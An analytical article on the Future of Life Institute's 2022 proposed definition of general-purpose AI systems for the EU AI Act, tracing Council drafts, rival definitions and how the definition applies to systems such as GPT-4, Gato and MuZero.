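# The Future of Life Institute's proposed definition of general-purpose AI systems for the EU AI Act

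## Why the draft AI Act needed a definition, 2021–2022

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI mainly by level of risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. While the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, were amending the draft, a dispute arose over systems that have no single use. For example, a large language model trained on large quantities of text can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Lawmakers called these general-purpose AI systems, and they needed a legal definition to settle which systems any special treatment would cover. In October 2022, five authors, most of them at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies,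 proposed a definition. Under it, a system is general-purpose if it can do a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody deliberately trained it to do.

### Rules that follow the use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) classified AI systems by what people would use them for. According to the European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the law would ban systems that posed an "unacceptable" risk and let companies sell a wide range of "high-risk" systems that met a set of requirements. The National Law Review described two lower classes. Providers of limited-risk systems only had to make users aware that they were dealing with a machine, and the Commission left alone minimal-risk systems, which it thought made up the vast majority.

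A system's class depended mostly on its intended purpose, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider was the person or company that developed a system, or had it developed, and marketed it under its own name. The provider set the purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because recruitment was on the high-risk list, a company that built software to rank job applicants had to manage risks and data quality, document the design, provide for human oversight, and meet an adequate standard of accuracy and security.

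The April 2021 draft assigned high-risk duties according to a system's intended purpose, which suits a product with one use. Now suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it without naming hiring as a use. A small recruitment firm writes instructions for the model, perhaps trains it further on old CVs, and turns it into a tool that ranks applicants. On a plain reading of the draft, the developer would owe nothing under the high-risk rules, because its model had no high-risk purpose. The recruitment firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties that came with it, including duties about training data it had never seen. If the firm ignored the law, no one else would have to check the model. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the effort to bring such systems under the Act to fitting "a square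 peg into a round hole".

### The Slovenian presidency leaves them out

The member state that holds the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021 and, after 18 governments had sent written comments, circulated a partial rewrite of the draft Act on 29 November. That rewrite, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), contained the first definition of a general-purpose AI system, as one "able to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples included image and speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation.

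Slovenia defined these systems to exclude them. It added a sentence to the definition of "intended purpose" so that general-purpose systems did not have one, and a new Article 52a under which selling such a system did not by itself trigger any duty. Anyone who later gave the system a purpose, by marketing it under their own name for that purpose or by building it into a regulated product, became the provider. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also interprets the changes as putting all general-purpose systems out of scope.

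For the hiring tool, this replaced a gap with an express rule that the recruitment firm carried all the duties. Slovenia wrote in a recital that the developer "should cooperate, as appropriate", but recitals, which form the explanatory preamble of an EU law, create no obligations of their own. The broad definition made the problem worse. It listed image recognition among the generally applicable functions, so the maker of a program that only recognises images could apparently claim the exclusion too.

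### The Future of Life Institute and its answer

FLI is a US charity listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, according to its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021). It is known in AI governance for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development. FLI began working on the Act before there was a draft. Its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, mentions feedback on the Commission's preparatory white paper and an open letter from European researchers, and says that FLI consulted outside experts, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, when forming its position.

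The first full statement of that position was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, published on 4 August 2021. A reader's literature note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, gives its three main recommendations: take account of the full and future risks of AI, strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, and boost European innovation. Under the first, FLI cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose output often linked Muslims with bombs and murder. The Commission's draft did little to address flaws like this, which are present in a model before anyone has given it a purpose.

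Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk did much of FLI's EU work. Brakel was the contact for a set of recommendations in March 2022 and Uuk for a paper in May, and they later wrote the *FLI Position Paper* (2023), FLI's advice for the final negotiations. Besides arguing for particular wording in the Act, FLI maintains a website about it, with the text of the law and tools for companies. One of the site's pages, Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), offers a fortnightly newsletter, which had over 40,000 subscribers by 2026 and which FLI calls "the go-to resource for EU policymakers".

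In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for reversing the Slovenian exclusion. FLI pointed out that a single language model could serve as the base for several hundred applied products, from chatbots to advertising copy, and that most applied language products relied on only a few such models. It proposed defining a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", with the Slovenian list of examples, and added its own condition that the system "is able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes".

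FLI explained the condition with an example. An image recognition system that finds signs of skin cancer has an intended purpose, and so does one that finds potholes in photographs of roads. A system that can do both has two largely unrelated purposes. A general-purpose system can have many more, along with uses that nobody intended. FLI's view contradicts Slovenia's premise that a system with many uses has no purpose in the legal sense. FLI treated such a system as having many purposes, each of which might be risky.

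The example also exposes a weakness in the wording. A company could deliberately train one program on both skin lesions and road surfaces, and the program would have two intended purposes without being general in any meaningful sense. FLI added that the definition "hinges on its ability to do several different tasks", but the definition itself kept the Council's term, "functions", instead of "tasks". The October 2022 paper then rejected "functions" as too vague to separate general-purpose systems from single-purpose ones.

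The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not change its definition or proposed articles over the summer. They are the same in a second copy of its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which FLI uploaded in August but which is still dated May. The second copy differs in other ways, such as having a longer list of example systems. It may not be a later draft, since it repeats a typing error from the March recommendations that the other copy does not have.

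The duties came in three new articles.

- **Article 4a** would have required providers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to those further down the supply chain, keep looking for new risks as people found new uses, and register their systems in an EU database.
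- **Article 4b** called for a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, before the system went on the market. A notified body, meaning an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do such checks, would take part in reviewing the provider's quality management and technical documentation.
- **Article 4c** dealt with companies that build on someone else's system. If they did one of the things listed in Article 28 of the draft, such as marketing a high-risk system under their own name, they became "one of the providers".

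Under these articles, an outside body would have reviewed the language model behind the hiring tool before the recruitment firm bought access to it. FLI wrote that third-party assessment would "guarantee" accurate and trustworthy systems, but it is hard to see how a review of procedures and paperwork could do that for a model with hundreds of uses. Article 4c also has a drafting problem. FLI said it wanted both the original developer and the adapting company to count as providers, but the article's second sentence makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". A developer's lawyer could read that as releasing the developer from all duties once the recruitment firm put its name on the tool.

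FLI took much of its argument for placing the burden on the developer from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI. If the Act left general-purpose systems out, their users would have to bring them up to the high-risk standard, which might be too expensive for a small firm or technically impossible. Even with a helpful developer, the recruitment firm would depend on it completely and would have no proper means of redress if the model caused harm. Small European companies might then give up on the best models, and innovation would concentrate further among the developers, whom FLI described as almost exclusively large American and Chinese multinationals. FLI also argued that assessing the model once, at the source, would be more efficient, because a bias in the model reaches every product built on it and hundreds of customers would otherwise have to repeat the same work. It added that the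 developer is in the best position to foresee uses and misuses.

The efficiency argument seems the strongest of these, at least for faults in the model itself. The recruitment firm cannot inspect the training data and can do little about a bias the model learned from it. But whether the tool treats applicants fairly also depends on which jobs it ranks them for and how the firm uses the ranking, which the developer does not know.

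### The French presidency brings them in

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and on 13 May circulated its own text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), dated March, had already used those article numbers with the same definition, and Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) lists FLI's later paper under 1 May. The shared numbering is weak evidence that FLI influenced the French text, because the content of the two sets of articles differs a good deal and FLI reported that France was considering moving the old article to 4a. FLI also credited the member of Parliament Axel Voss with an earlier version of the idea of covering these systems.

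France changed the definition in three ways. It defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider" to perform generally applicable functions, whereas Slovenia and FLI had defined it by what it was able to do. The definition applied however the system reached the market, "including as open source software". Slovenia had mentioned open source only to say that the exclusion covered it. France also stated that such a system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and become part of many other AI systems.

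Basing the definition on intention brought back some of the original difficulty. A developer that marketed a broad language model only for drafting insurance letters could argue that it had never intended the model to perform any generally applicable function, whatever else the model could do. Yet a program that could only translate was covered, because translation was on the list of such functions.

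The duties applied to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as parts of such systems. For these, under France's text, the words "intended purpose" in the requirements were to be read as possible high-risk use. This closed the gap in the hiring case, because the model's developer now had duties if someone could use the model for hiring, even if the developer had never suggested it and whether or not the customer trained the model further. The developer had to manage risks, ensure data quality, document the system, provide instructions and meet the accuracy and security standards. France left out record-keeping and human oversight, which would be hard to arrange before anyone knows the use.

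The French rules were more lenient than FLI's proposal. Developers would assess their own compliance, without an outside body, and small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from the general-purpose duties. Other developers could avoid those duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. That condition should be hard to meet for a language model on open sale, though much would depend on who enforced it. If the exclusion held, the recruitment firm would be no better off than before.

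### The industry case, and the Council's final position

Business groups thought France had gone too far. On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by BSA, which represents software companies, asked the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. According to BSA's summary of their joint statement (BSA 2022), including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", severely damage open-source development in Europe, and undermine the uptake of AI. The employers' federation BusinessEurope repeated the argument about the risk-based approach before the Council voted.

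The argument is serious because the Commission had tied risk to use, and a language model that mostly drafts emails poses little risk by that measure. If a conceivable use in hiring is enough to trigger high-risk duties, almost any capable model will be subject to them, and its developer will have to prepare for uses it cannot list. The groups wanted the duties to stay with the company that chose the risky use, so hiring tools would still be regulated. In *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022), Matteo Quattrocchi of BSA said that obligations should go to "the entities best placed" to deal with them. FLI had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar principle. Neither side's answer fits every duty, because the developer is better placed to correct the model and the recruitment firm is better placed to supervise its use. The exclusion would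 have left the firm without any right to the developer's help.

The Council settled its negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept France's definition almost word for word, including the provider's intention and the mention of open source, both of which had been there since May. The duties grew on paper, since all the high-risk requirements would now apply to general-purpose systems with a possible high-risk use. But they would apply only through implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission would adopt within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, after a consultation and an impact assessment. These acts could adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible. Developers could still opt out by excluding high-risk uses.

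This postponed the argument over the supply chain and did not satisfy industry. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should not be left to the EU's administration. Under the Council's text, the developer in the hiring example could work out whether its model was a general-purpose system, but would have to wait for the Commission to set out its obligations.

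## The definition the five authors proposed, 2022–2023

In *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) argued that the wording under discussion could not distinguish general-purpose systems from single-purpose ones, and proposed a replacement. The paper began as a four-page working paper meant to "spark a discussion", dated 5 October 2022, two months before the Council settled its position. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez led the project and did most of the writing. He, Anthony Aguirre, Risto Uuk and Claire Boine were working for FLI at the time, and the fifth author, Matija Franklin, was a doctoral student at University College London.

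The group also argued for its definition in *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site. The journal Digital Society published the paper as a short communication in 2023. The definition stayed the same, but the journal version added newer examples, such as GPT-4, and a note that Parliament had by then adopted a similar definition.

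### Earlier uses of the term

Before the AI Act, few people wrote about general-purpose AI systems, and those who did meant very different things by the term. Some meant machines at least as capable as humans, which could handle unfamiliar surroundings and work that still requires a person's understanding of context. Others meant software with fairly limited abilities. Gutierrez and colleagues found the term applied to a medical simulation that predicted the results of different treatments for any disease, and to a program that helped patent examiners analyse text.

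The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions of general-purpose AI in 2023 and found no convergence, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Many of the definitions confused general-purpose systems with generative AI or with foundation models, which are trained on broad data for others to adapt. Lawmakers therefore could not borrow an agreed definition from researchers and had to decide what kind of generality mattered for the Act.

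### Four kinds of generality

Gutierrez and colleagues considered four possible criteria for the definition: ability, domain, task and output. Abilities are broad kinds of processing, such as vision, language or reasoning. Domains are the sectors of the economy that use a system. Tasks are specific types of problems, goals or actions. Outputs are the results, such as an essay, an image or a series of moves in a game.

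A system can be general in one of these ways and narrow in the others. An image classifier, which assigns a label to each picture, has one ability, does one task and produces a narrow range of outputs, but both hospitals and factories can use it. Driving a car is a single task that may need many abilities. The image classifier could therefore count as general-purpose if the law measured generality by domain, and a self-driving car could if the law measured it by ability, even though the car has a clear purpose.

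The paper also distinguishes generality from capability. Capability is how well a system does something, and generality is how broadly and evenly that competence is spread. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but very narrow. A system can also be general but mediocre at everything it does.

This distinction comes from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), in which Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues show how to measure capability and generality separately. They plot an agent's average performance ψ(h), from 0 to 1, against the difficulty h of the problems. Capability is the area under the curve over all difficulties, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Generality depends on the curve's shape. It is highest when the agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond, and it falls as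 successes and failures become more scattered across difficulties.

They illustrate this with two agents that each solve 15 of 24 problems. One reliably solves easy problems of every kind but fails on hard ones. The other fails throughout one subject, even on the easy questions. Their averages are equal, but the first is more general because it can be relied on for all the easy problems. In real tests with letter-series puzzles, one human was also more general than a computer program but less capable.

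Gutierrez and colleagues took over the distinction without the measurement. Their definition has no scale of difficulty and no minimum standard of performance.

### Tasks instead of functions

They chose tasks because every AI system performs some, whatever its sector or outputs, so tasks offer a consistent way to compare systems. The OECD.AI post adds that "task" is already a standard term in machine learning research. The term is also fairly concrete. Summarising a text, labelling data and answering a certain class of questions all qualify as tasks, but "processing text" is too vague.

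The Council's term "functions" had no settled meaning in the draft Act, where it appeared 12 times in senses as different as a person's role and a system working as intended. In the Council's definition of general-purpose AI, it seemed to mean abilities, which is why the definition covered ordinary image classifiers.

In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) thought that the Council's wording might cover even linear regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that wording, and another 13% were not sure. A category that includes nearly half of AI start-ups is not much use for singling out unusual systems, even if some of the 45% were right.

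### The definition, clause by clause

Under the proposed definition, a system is general-purpose if it "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks". At least some of them must be tasks that nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it to do.

The word "can" makes the test depend on what the system is able to do. The provider's intention and marketing are irrelevant, unlike in the French and Council texts. Boine and Rolnick later said explicitly that a provider need not have meant its system to be general. Their example is GPT-4, which could play chess although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. It had probably learned the game from matches described in its training data, and it played badly, sometimes misplacing pieces. Since the definition sets no standard of performance, even playing chess badly presumably counts as accomplishing a task.

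"Be adapted" also covers systems that need more work before they can do a task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text, and developers then fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected examples) for jobs such as translation and coding. The phrase may also apply to products with only one advertised use. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that certain prompts let them use GPT-3's other abilities. By the same reasoning, the recruitment firm's tool for ranking applicants might be a general-purpose system if its users could get it to translate or write code. Gutierrez and colleagues do not discuss that case, and it would be odd to classify a tool with such an obvious purpose as general-purpose.

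The phrase "a range of distinct tasks" excludes a system that does the same thing for many customers. For example, a program that only translates has a fixed purpose, even if many industries use it.

The most important part of the definition is the condition about training, which fixes the weakness in FLI's May 2022 wording. Under the new definition, the program for skin cancer and potholes has a fixed purpose because its developer trained it for both tasks.

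Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain how language models can do tasks for which nobody trained them. The developer hides words in a huge collection of text and trains the model to fill them in, using the hidden words as the correct answers. To do this well across arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for many other tasks. A task-specific system is instead trained on examples of one task, each paired with the correct answer.

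Gutierrez and colleagues describe the difference in much the same way. Developers of a fixed-purpose system choose its tasks and then train it to do them, while developers of a general-purpose system train it first and then choose tasks for it, perhaps fine-tuning it for them.

The words "intentionally and specifically" are less clear than this summary. A developer might add thousands of chess games to a language model's training data in the hope that it will learn to play. That training is intentional, but it may not be specific, since the model is still only learning to predict text. Chess is therefore an untrained task if training must be both intentional and specific to count, but not if either is enough. In 2023, Boine and Rolnick restated the definition to cover tasks "potentially including" untrained ones. This avoids the ambiguity but no longer requires that any of the tasks be untrained,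 so the program for skin cancer and potholes could again be general-purpose.

### Which systems are in and which are out

The paper's examples of general-purpose systems include the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM, the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and two DeepMind systems, Gato and MuZero. These systems differ in the kinds of data they handle, how their developers trained them and whether they go on learning, but the definition does not depend on these differences. It would also cover a future AI with human-level abilities, as one general-purpose system among others.

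The definition excludes image classifiers and systems for recognising voices or validating identities. According to the OECD.AI post, policymakers can easily identify the intended purpose of such systems, even when different industries use them. That is doubtful in some cases. A face-matching program does only one task, but one customer may use it to unlock phones and another to look for suspects in a crowd. Its developer may know no more about the final use than the language model's developer did in the hiring example. The definition leaves this part of the original gap open, though a regulator knows what the program does and can test it.

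The definition also excludes voice assistants assembled from separate models, each trained for one job. The OECD.AI post counts a single system as general-purpose if it can do tasks that nobody trained it for, but does not count a product that bundles many fixed-purpose systems. The distinction is sensible because a regulator can examine the bundled systems one at a time.

But components can do something together that none of them does alone. A speech recogniser, a translation program and a speech synthesiser, once connected, can interpret a conversation between two people, which is arguably a new task. The paper looks at the components and treats them all as fixed-purpose if each is limited to the task it was trained for. However, the definition applies to "an AI system", and the interpreter as a whole is also a system.

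*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, adopts the 2022 definition word for word but directs most of its advice at the large model at the core of a typical system. Barrett and colleagues may shift the emphasis back to systems if developers start building powerful systems out of many smaller models.

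Gato is listed as an example of a general-purpose system, but it is closer to the boundary with fixed-purpose systems than that suggests. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on 604 "distinct tasks", including playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It achieved over half the score of an expert system on more than 450 of them. Although this range is wide, the developers had chosen those tasks and trained Gato to do them, which fits Gutierrez and colleagues' description of a fixed-purpose system.

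The claim that Gato is general-purpose rests mainly on how it adapts to new tasks. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data for a smaller version, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Broad earlier training helped most on two tasks, a balancing problem and a simulated assembly job. On a navigation game, training only on similar games worked about as well as broad training. On the Atari game Boxing, earlier training did not help at all, and a network without it seemed to do better.

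A test with a real robot gave a clearer result. In the full-sized Gato's training data, the robot only put red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained from scratch on the new task. Gato therefore meets the definition if stacking different colours counts as a distinct task.

Gutierrez and colleagues' use of MuZero as an example looks like a mistake. MuZero learns to play games without knowing the rules in advance, and they cite it as a system that begins in complete ignorance of its surroundings and continuously learns about them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested it on 57 Atari games and three board games, but they trained it separately for each one. They used 16 of Google's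 TPU chips for training on each board game and 8 for each Atari game, plus many more to generate practice games. Reed and colleagues also point out that systems of this kind keep the same design from game to game but have different learned parameters for each.

The MuZero network that plays Go can therefore play only Go, and its developers trained it to do that, so it has a fixed purpose by the paper's own test. The learning method is general, but applying it to a new game means training a new network. If that counts as being able to "be adapted", almost any machine learning method would be general-purpose. Barrett and colleagues still list MuZero as a general-purpose system.

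### Difficulties in applying it

If fine-tuning makes Gato general-purpose, then retraining arguably does the same for an image classifier. Using an established technique called transfer learning, a developer can teach a network that recognises animals to recognise skin lesions with a fairly small number of new pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but say that it is less common in task-specific systems, because rebuilding the model is usually simpler. But the definition depends on what a system can be adapted to do, regardless of how often developers adapt it.

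Uuk and colleagues suggest a better answer, which is that a face recogniser is limited to what it learned in training, while a general-purpose system can learn to classify new kinds of objects, often from a description or a few examples. This implies that adaptation should count only when it is easy, and Boine and Rolnick likewise write of adapting systems "with minimal effort". Such a limit would exclude most image classifiers, but the 2022 definition does not contain one. It would also be hard to set, because a classifier might well learn a new category from less than Gato's 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes to record.

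The definition also doesn't specify how many tasks make up a "range". Two might be enough, or it might take fifty. Any count would depend on how finely someone divides up the tasks, since summarising contracts and summarising medical notes could be one task or two. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) shows that a system can look very general if its use is described as "social media" and narrow if it is described as "next-token prediction". Uuk and Gutierrez, who had both worked on the 2022 definition, accepted in their paper with Tamkin that people would need to know what counts as a distinct task, whichever definition the EU chose. This hardly matters for large language models, which would pass any reasonable threshold, but it does for smaller products, such as a speech recogniser that can also identify the language and guess the speaker's mood.

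The condition about training may be hard for a regulator to check, because the developer knows what it trained the system to do and the regulator may not. A company that wanted to avoid the rules could list many tasks in its training records and claim that it had intended them all. This would be difficult, because the regulator would need to find only a few tasks missing from the list, and users of a language model keep finding new ones. But to show that nobody trained the model for a task, the regulator would still need access to the training records and some confidence that they were accurate.

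The condition also becomes harder to apply as developers train single models on hundreds of tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot-control model trained on 240 tasks and fine-tuned on another 13. Its developers also fine-tuned earlier versions on unfamiliar tasks, had them generate practice data, and used that data to train the next version. The next version was therefore trained on tasks that had been new to the one before. Under the definition, a model trained for every task anyone could think of would have a fixed purpose, even though no system would have more uses. Such a model is unlikely ever to exist, but the example shows that how a system was trained is only a rough guide to whether it has a fixed purpose. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by holding that a general-purpose model remains one after fine-tuning for a particular task, because it still relies on the same broad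 internal representation.

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was largely qualitative. They added that generality comes in degrees, and that a system is more general-purpose if it performs a wider variety of tasks and was specifically trained for fewer of them. This is a reasonable way to think about Gato, but providers cannot tell from it whether they have legal duties unless someone sets a threshold.

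Task performance metrics could in principle supply a numerical threshold, though the paper says this needs "significant further research". The measure from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would not be enough by itself, because its scores depend heavily on the tasks and difficulty scale chosen. Uuk and colleagues warned that companies might deliberately fail to complete a required number of tasks or reach a required test score in order to stay below a threshold. According to the 2022 paper, the definition would probably need continuous updating in any case. The paper mentioned a proposal by members of Parliament for a subgroup of the planned Artificial Intelligence Board to deal with such questions.

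## Rival definitions and FLI's part in the negotiations, 2022–2023

Several other groups proposed definitions of general-purpose systems, and they disagreed about what to measure. In June 2023, Uuk and colleagues listed five proposals from outside the EU institutions, including one that Uuk and Gutierrez had helped to write. Uuk and colleagues treated "functions", "tasks" and "purposes" as names for the same thing. This hides a disagreement, because an image classifier has only one task but may serve a different purpose for each customer.

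### Purposes, data, value and test scores

Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation stayed closest to the Act's own vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a November 2022 brief, they described general-purpose systems as "provided without a specific intended purpose" and able to serve many purposes, including some the provider had not foreseen or declared. They meant this to explain the Council's wording, and quoted the FLI paper's definition in a footnote.

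This description covers much more than language models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out object-detection models through their cloud services, often without specifying a use, and Gahntz and Pershan counted these as general-purpose AI too. Gutierrez and colleagues excluded image recognition systems because these systems do only what their developers trained them to do.

Gahntz and Pershan cared most about how to divide duties between a model's developer and the company using it. In their example, a company rents a language model and fine-tunes it to summarise job applicants' writing samples. The company has never seen the training data, so it cannot document it, and the developer cannot test for a use it does not know about. They wanted the developer to meet every requirement it could and undergo a conformity assessment, while the company handled human oversight and realistic testing.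 The same reasoning applies to any rented model, however narrow, which is a good argument for a test based on purposes. But the provider decides which purposes to declare, so a developer could apparently leave the category by selling its language model as a tool for drafting emails.

Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, described general-purpose AI models by how developers build them. They wrote that the models are trained on "especially large datasets to perform many tasks", which makes them easy to adapt to narrower tasks through transfer learning. A regulator could check the size of a dataset more easily than a developer's intentions, but Engler and Renda did not say how large the dataset must be. Their description also fits a model whose developer chose all of its tasks in advance, which would be fixed-purpose under the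 FLI paper's definition.

Their definition used the word "models", which Uuk and colleagues changed to "systems" when listing it. The difference matters in the hiring example, where one company makes the language model and another makes the system that ranks applicants.

FLI helped to fund the study, but the study's recommendations were milder than FLI's. Engler and Renda suggested only "soft commitments" for developers of general-purpose models. They also wanted the Act to discourage high-risk products that access such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy. The seller of such a product cannot fully observe the model, let alone control it. That recommendation would have steered the recruitment firm away from renting a language model.

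Siméon Campos and Romain Laurent edited the FLI definition in 2023. Their version covers systems that can accomplish "distinct valuable tasks", including some they were not "specifically trained" for. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) explain in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* that Campos and Laurent were concerned with safety and thought that counting tasks a system could be adapted to do made the definition too broad. For example, a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned for translation poses little risk and could not easily do anything else.

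Removing "be adapted to" excludes an image classifier that would qualify only because a developer could retrain it. With "intentionally" removed, chess still counts as a task a language model was not specifically trained for, even if its developer added chess games to the training data. But a model that needs fine-tuning before it is useful might not count, even if hundreds of products depend on it. "Valuable" is also hard to apply, because writing malware is valuable mainly to criminals but is one of the tasks a regulator would most want to know about.

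Nicolas Moës of The Future Society had proposed a numerical test in April 2022. Uuk and colleagues report that, in his preferred version, a system is general-purpose if it scores above x% on a standard EU test of generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. As a temporary measure, he suggested asking whether people could reasonably foresee the system doing, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks (perhaps ten or more) from an official EU list. These tests would give providers a definite answer, but only after someone had chosen x, written the list and set up the institute. Neither test depends on how the system learned its tasks, so a program deliberately trained for ten listed tasks would qualify under the temporary one.

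Triguero and colleagues were more interested in research than legislation, and defined generality by degrees. A "closed-world" system handles a fixed set of tasks, T₁ to Tₙ, that its developers know about during training. An "open-world" system must also handle new tasks, Tₙ₊₁ to Tₙ₊ₖ, which arrive later, often with little data. How advanced a system is depends on how well it adapts, how competent it is in areas it was not trained for, how little data it needs, and whether it recognises its own limits. They thought that no existing system could diagnose its own weaknesses.

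Triguero and colleagues count closed-world systems as general-purpose, but under the FLI paper's definition these systems have a fixed purpose. A lawmaker using Triguero's scheme would still have to choose a cut-off, and the obvious one, between closed-world and open-world systems, is roughly the cut-off already in the FLI definition.

Two products show how far the definitions diverge: an image classifier that a cloud company rents out without specifying a use, and a program trained to find both skin cancer and potholes. On a plain reading, the definitions apply to them as follows.

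| Definition | What decides | Is the image classifier general-purpose? | Is the skin cancer and pothole program general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council (2022) | The provider intends generally applicable functions | Yes | Yes |
| Gutierrez and colleagues | Some tasks without intentional and specific training | No | No |
| Gahntz and Pershan | No specific intended purpose | Yes | No |
| Engler and Renda | Large datasets, many tasks and easy transfer | Unclear | Probably not |
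| Campos and Laurent | Valuable tasks without specific training | No | No |
| Moës (temporary version) | About ten tasks from an official list | No | No |
| Triguero and colleagues | Several tasks, with degrees of generality | No | Yes, as a closed-world system |

### The case for a broad definition

Some researchers thought the Council was right to define general-purpose AI broadly. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief led by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru, Mozilla's Gahntz and others. According to Mozilla's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 institutions and individuals had joined them. They wanted the Act to cover a spectrum of technologies, not just chatbots and large language models, and recommended the Council's definition as a model.

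Their main reason was that companies further down the supply chain cannot fully correct the harmful effects of developers' choices about data and design. This is equally true of language models and face-matching programs, but the FLI definition excludes face-matching programs.

But the Council's definition conflicts with another of the signatories' demands, that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The definition depends on the provider's intention, so a developer could try to avoid it by stating a narrower intention. The FLI paper's definition does not have this problem, and it isn't limited to chatbots, since it also covers image generators and some robots. FLI's earlier wording from May 2022, which combined the Council's list of functions with the words "able to", might have suited the signatories better than either definition.

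A broad definition also affects many small companies. In Andreas Liebl and Till Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which Uuk and colleagues cited, 45% of start-ups called their systems general-purpose. Some may have misunderstood the law, while others may have had good reason for their answer because they had built their products on a large language model. Uuk and colleagues pointed out that the draft had no clear criteria for including or excluding systems.

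Boine, who co-wrote the FLI paper with four others, and Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, thought the problem went beyond the definition. They argued that the Act's high-risk rules were written as if a developer chooses a purpose first and then builds a system for it. For example, the rules require training data that suit the people the system will be used on, but the developer of a language model doesn't know who those people will be. The schools and local authorities that use the model might know, but they rarely have the money or expertise to make it comply.

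They also mention an experiment in which researchers used a large language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A general-purpose model can therefore do the work of a high-risk tool without being designed for it.

Boine and Rolnick rejected defining these systems by a general level of capability because they thought that what people could use a system for mattered more. More capable systems can usually do more kinds of things, but not always.

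### Four ways to identify a general-purpose system

The follow-up by Uuk and colleagues, dated 1 June 2023, tried to make "distinct tasks" a criterion regulators could apply. They wanted a test that was practical, meaning simple and not too burdensome; flexible enough to work for language, vision, speech and robotics; and future-proof, meaning able to cope with technical advances. They considered four approaches.

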